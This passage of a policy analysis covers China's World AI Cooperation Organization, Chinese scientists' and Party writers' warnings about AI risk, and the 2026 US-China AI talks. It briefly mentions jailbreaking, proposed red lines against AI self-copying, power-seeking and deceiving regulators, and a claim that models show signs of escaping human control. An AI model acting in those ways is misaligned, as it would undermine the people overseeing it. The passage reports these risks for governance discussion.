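The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments released another plan on the day of the speech. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The economic planning agency led the work rather than the CAC, which is a small sign that Beijing sees international cooperation on AI as a branch of development policy.

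Leaders from the region mostly made similar requests. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help fighting online scams and human trafficking, though Thailand is not among the 37 signatories that SESEC names.

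### A new organization outside the UN

China had insisted since 2023 that AI governance belongs in the UN, but then founded WAICO outside it. Beijing says WAICO supports the UN. The WAICO agreement invokes the UN Charter, and according to SESEC, the organization is meant to help carry out the UN's development goals and the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. This is consistent as far as it goes, since many organizations outside the UN system run programs that serve UN goals.

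Secretary-General António Guterres helped China's case by attending the signing, but his remarks, as Caixin Global summarizes them, were more reserved about the organization itself. Guterres praised China's open-source models as valuable to the world and said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building. He said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. He also asked for mutually recognized standards, based on international law, for model testing, risk identification and liability. China's plan suggests mutual recognition of safety tests but does not mention liability, which Chinese courts handle under domestic law.

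China's Action Plan endorsed the two UN bodies on AI in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly settled how they would work in resolution 79/325 (2025). The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can impose rules on China or anyone else. In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report on AI's capabilities, risks and effects, which it wanted to keep free of undue optimism or pessimism. The functions that SESEC and RCC list for WAICO include no comparable scientific role. The UN bodies could therefore assess and discuss AI while WAICO trains people and brings buyers and suppliers together.

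WAICO and the UN may still compete over standards and political influence. SESEC sees WAICO as part of an "alternative governance architecture" and compares it to the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD's AI principles. A separate organization also spares Beijing the kind of compromises it had to make over the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution. In WAICO, China can work with governments that have chosen to join, and neither Washington nor Brussels has a seat that would let it change the result. If China already controlled the UN's work on AI, as some critics fear, it would have less reason to create a separate organization.

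### State control, or a container for projects

Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, gives the harshest assessment in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Central European institute for Asian studies. He argues that Beijing's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", the claim that each state may govern its own part of the internet as it likes, and that in practice this means deferring to "state control of information". Without replacing any existing body, WAICO could make China's approach seem normal by training officials, setting technical standards and bringing governments together. Members could then promote that approach in more influential forums.

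Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it may be a mistake to start from norms. Blablová writes that, on the evidence so far, WAICO is mostly an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. Little was known in August about its funding or how it would work. Its appeal is access to technology, and China may look like the steadier partner while American rules on foreign access to frontier models keep changing. If Chinese norms spread, they would spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. WAICO would also give Beijing a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

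Both accounts expect China's influence to grow through practical cooperation, but they differ on what that cooperation is for. Xi's pledges support Blablová's account, because training places, application centers and weather warnings are extensions of ordinary aid. Caster can point to Ma's statement that the organization would start with technical and ethical guidelines, and to the work on standards in RCC's list. China did not have to negotiate the Action Plan with 192 other states, so the plan's omission of human rights also supports Caster's view of Beijing's preferences.

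It is weaker evidence that WAICO will spread censorship. A principle of sovereignty permits a government to control information but does not require it to, and Brazil or South Africa could accept Chinese training and computing power without changing its laws on speech. The courses and the first standards will be better evidence than the founding principles. Blablová's reading would gain support if the courses teach flood forecasting, and Caster's would if they teach how to filter chatbot answers.

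Blablová also sees a possible safety benefit. Some studies have found leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged tougher testing, it could make models safer in the many countries that use them. None of WAICO's known functions would require developers to take such tests, so members or customers would have to insist on them.

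Chatham House places more emphasis on China's technology. It argues that China's bid to write the rules would attract little support without models like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out just before the conference with weights that anyone could download. Limits on the export of model weights would therefore make the bid less appealing. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that companies that give their weights away cannot charge much for them and may run short of money to keep up. WAICO's members would have little say over either problem, since the decisions rest with Chinese companies and the commerce ministry.

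Beijing answers its critics by saying that the organization gives developing countries a voice they lack elsewhere. Guo said in November that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, and invited more countries to join. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), podcast notes from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, also presents WAICO as strengthening the Global South's representation. The membership partly supports this claim, since 13 of the first 37 signatories are African. Whether these countries gain a real voice will depend on the Council.

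The signings also mean that Basu's Carnegie essay of May 2026 is out of date on formal support. It judged that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but two months later 28 governments besides China's signed the WAICO agreement on a single day, including large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Chatham House reports, from a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing wants many more to join. However, more than 140 states had sponsored China's resolution in 2024, when sponsorship required nothing of them, and only about a quarter as many have joined WAICO. By 9 November, none of the other signatories had ratified the agreement before China.

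## Chinese scholars, the Party's journal and talks with Washington on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Some of China's leading AI scholars want international institutions to do more than their government has proposed, including checking how each country regulates its own laboratories. By 2026 even the Party's press was printing warnings that AI might threaten human survival. That year China also resumed official talks on AI with the United States, outside both the UN and WAICO.

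### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has chaired the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up in 2019. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has sat on that committee and on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Zeng also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, according to People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Both men advise the state but do not speak for it. Their views still matter because Chinese policy does not all come from Xi Jinping, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out. Officials also draw on what Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the "world of ideas".

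Xue's main complaint is that many bodies deal with AI and none of them is in charge. He has described this as a "regime complex", political scientists' term for institutions that overlap in subject but differ in membership. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he called the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Xue's complaint supports Beijing's case for giving the UN a central role, but it gives less support to WAICO, which adds another body.

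He also worries that rules lag behind the technology. In May 2024 Xue, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and other scientists published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They called for national agencies with the expertise and authority to act quickly, and asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. China does not require a license to train a model, so the controls Xue endorsed go well beyond Chinese law.

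Zeng has given stronger warnings, telling the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He added that people had not yet given superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every respect, any practical reason to protect them. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used milder language that month, comparing AI to a runaway horse and asking that humans always be able to press a stop button. By then Zeng had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

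Zeng reached a much larger Chinese audience on 9 January 2026, when People's Daily published his dialogue with one of its commentators. In the English excerpts, published by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says developers can handle privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defense and testing. He thinks superintelligence is a different problem, because its abilities could turn a small mismatch with human values into a catastrophe. Today's models learn human preferences largely from people's ratings of their answers, and Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He hopes such a system could instead develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. This is more an ambition than a method. On Sanders's panel three months later, he said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

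Zeng advised slowing AI development a little and laying a foundation for safety first. He also wanted an "efficient and effective international institution" to coordinate AI governance and ensure safety, and said the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue should be developed further. Beijing's main statements on AI do not ask developers to slow down, and the 2023 Initiative supports only "discussions" about an institution. Zeng still praised the Initiative, and he did not ask for inspections or penalties. Publication in People's Daily does not make his advice policy, but it shows that a Chinese scientist can argue for slower AI development in the Party's main newspaper.

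### The scientists' red lines

Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, along with Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The association is a network of existing universities and research institutes that represents them abroad, and it has no authority over companies. MIRI calls it China's own AI safety institute, but it is only loosely comparable to Britain's, which is a government body that tests models.

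Yao has also joined foreign scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, the participants proposed five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
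- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They also proposed that a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its rules. Such an audit would give outsiders leverage over national law, which is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's "full respect" for differences in national policy. A later statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that others could verify. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers several of the same dangers, including deception of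 evaluators, but it is only advisory.

Some lawyers who advise on Chinese policy are moving more cautiously in the same direction. AI Safety in China summarized a 2025 article in Science by a group that included employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek and the lead drafters of two scholarly proposals for an AI law. The group defended China's exemptions for research and open-source models as good for innovation, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and asked Chinese developers to provide better evidence of their safety measures.

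### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a starker warning than most officials had given. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, written under the pen name Qing Yuan (2026), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. The essay lists this danger last among those that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can manage such risks alone.

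The essay describes existing institutions much as Xue does. Qing Yuan writes that negotiations on a global standard often take years, and that forums issue declarations without coordinating with each other. Governments also have no common rules on which software flaws to report or when. In 2026, according to the essay, this delayed the response to flaws in widely used open-source models, one of which hurt companies in dozens of countries. Qing Yuan calls the UN the most authoritative and representative forum, but says it has struggled to coordinate the others because of "multiple complex factors". This is a notable admission in a Party journal, since Beijing has argued for the UN's central role since 2023.

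The essay's proposals are milder than its account of the problem. Qing Yuan defends each state's right to choose its own form of regulation and opposes imposing a single template. Qing Yuan also calls for safety red lines, but does not list them or say who would enforce them. Qing Yuan argues that rivalry makes a full agreement unlikely soon, so countries should first build trust by working together on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

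Starting small makes some sense when two rivals barely trust each other, but neither government would learn how to check the other's laboratories by sharing a flood-warning system. By Qing Yuan's own account, AI is also advancing faster than the diplomacy, so the gravest danger could arrive while diplomats are still working on the easy subjects.

Readers disagree about whether the essay signals a change of policy. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the key phrase as a looser "intelligence burst" rather than an "intelligence explosion".

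The essay shows a change in language more clearly than a change in policy. In July Xi had spoken of measures "to forestall loss of control", and Qing Yuan repeated this concern and added the threat to survival. The recommendations, however, are mostly familiar: national choice, help for the Global South, and roles for the UN and WAICO. On 27 November the journal's website republished the first part as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*, with the survival warning intact. The editors evidently stood by the warning, but the extract adds no new position.

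### Talks with Washington

China and the United States held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal discussion of AI risks then lapsed until 2026.

Unofficial contacts continued. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019. These contacts have limits. Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic, the American AI company, had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

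Official talks resumed after President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had hinted at a broader aim before the summit. Xie wanted the two countries to compete on safety and to "check brakes before setting off".

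Chinese scholars offered more detailed proposals. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua center, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel crisis exercises, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She was especially worried that one government might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed taking the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia. He thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so he also proposed working out specific limits.

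Cai Cuihong of Fudan University attached conditions to talks with Washington. China would exchange information about incidents and testing methods, but it would not let Washington define the risks and review Chinese technology against them. Cai also warned against a closed club of technological powers that excluded the Global South. A bilateral channel is hard to reconcile with that warning and with China's usual case for the UN. Sun answers that the two countries have greater responsibilities because of their capabilities and do not intend to form a "G2".

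The American debate did not follow party lines. Republican Senator James Lankford supported talks, and Democratic Senator Andy Kim was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner" and expected intellectual property theft. The two governments had signed nothing on AI by 19 September, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

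Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days later and proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place, presumably meaning the first of the new series. But Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of Xi's visit to the White House he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with what Xi said beside Trump hours later, that AI must always be under human control.

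The visit did produce one concrete result. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In its summary of the talks, China also said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

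The two sides gave less consistent accounts of the next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's record, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the countries should improve communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The record doesn't mention guardrails or an agreement on military decisions, and it attributes no remarks on AI to Trump.

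The September channel is a firmer achievement than the commitment Bessent described, because both governments announced it. China's omission of that commitment from its summary doesn't amount to a denial, since its summaries of such meetings are often brief. But Bessent described a commitment much wider than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and neither government had endorsed even the non-binding text at February's summit on military AI. Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump was still warning on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that regulation could hamper innovation. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found little of substance in Trump's press conference afterwards.

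### How far Beijing would go

MIRI takes the hopeful view that Beijing has been open to working with other countries on AI rules since at least 2017. Its memo quotes Xi, Premier Li Qiang and several other officials. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, for instance, warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. He said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the UN. So many senior officials have repeated this message for years that it is unlikely to be a slip or one diplomat's enthusiasm.

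The memo is weaker as evidence of what China would accept. MIRI wants a global halt and chose encouraging statements. It also sets scholars such as Zeng alongside officials who can commit the country. Few of the statements describe a limit that China would place on its own developers. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is an exception, but it places no burden on Chinese AI companies.

*Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* (Palmer, 2026) argues that the two leaders have fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed some of September's American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Thorbecke's earlier Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), describes Beijing's more immediate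 fear as people using AI to tear society apart. China's detailed rules on what chatbots say fit that description well.

The September complaint and the *Qiushi* warning can be reconciled, because a government can believe that AI might escape control and still suspect American companies of using that danger to protect their lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on relations in November, and such restrictions can only increase that suspicion.

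This leaves room for the narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks that Campbell (2026) thought possible in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, but probably not for a joint slowdown. Chinese companies are meanwhile pursuing AI that improves itself, one of the things the scientists most wanted to restrict. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". An incident channel might help the two governments respond if such a system went wrong, but it would not stop a company from building one.
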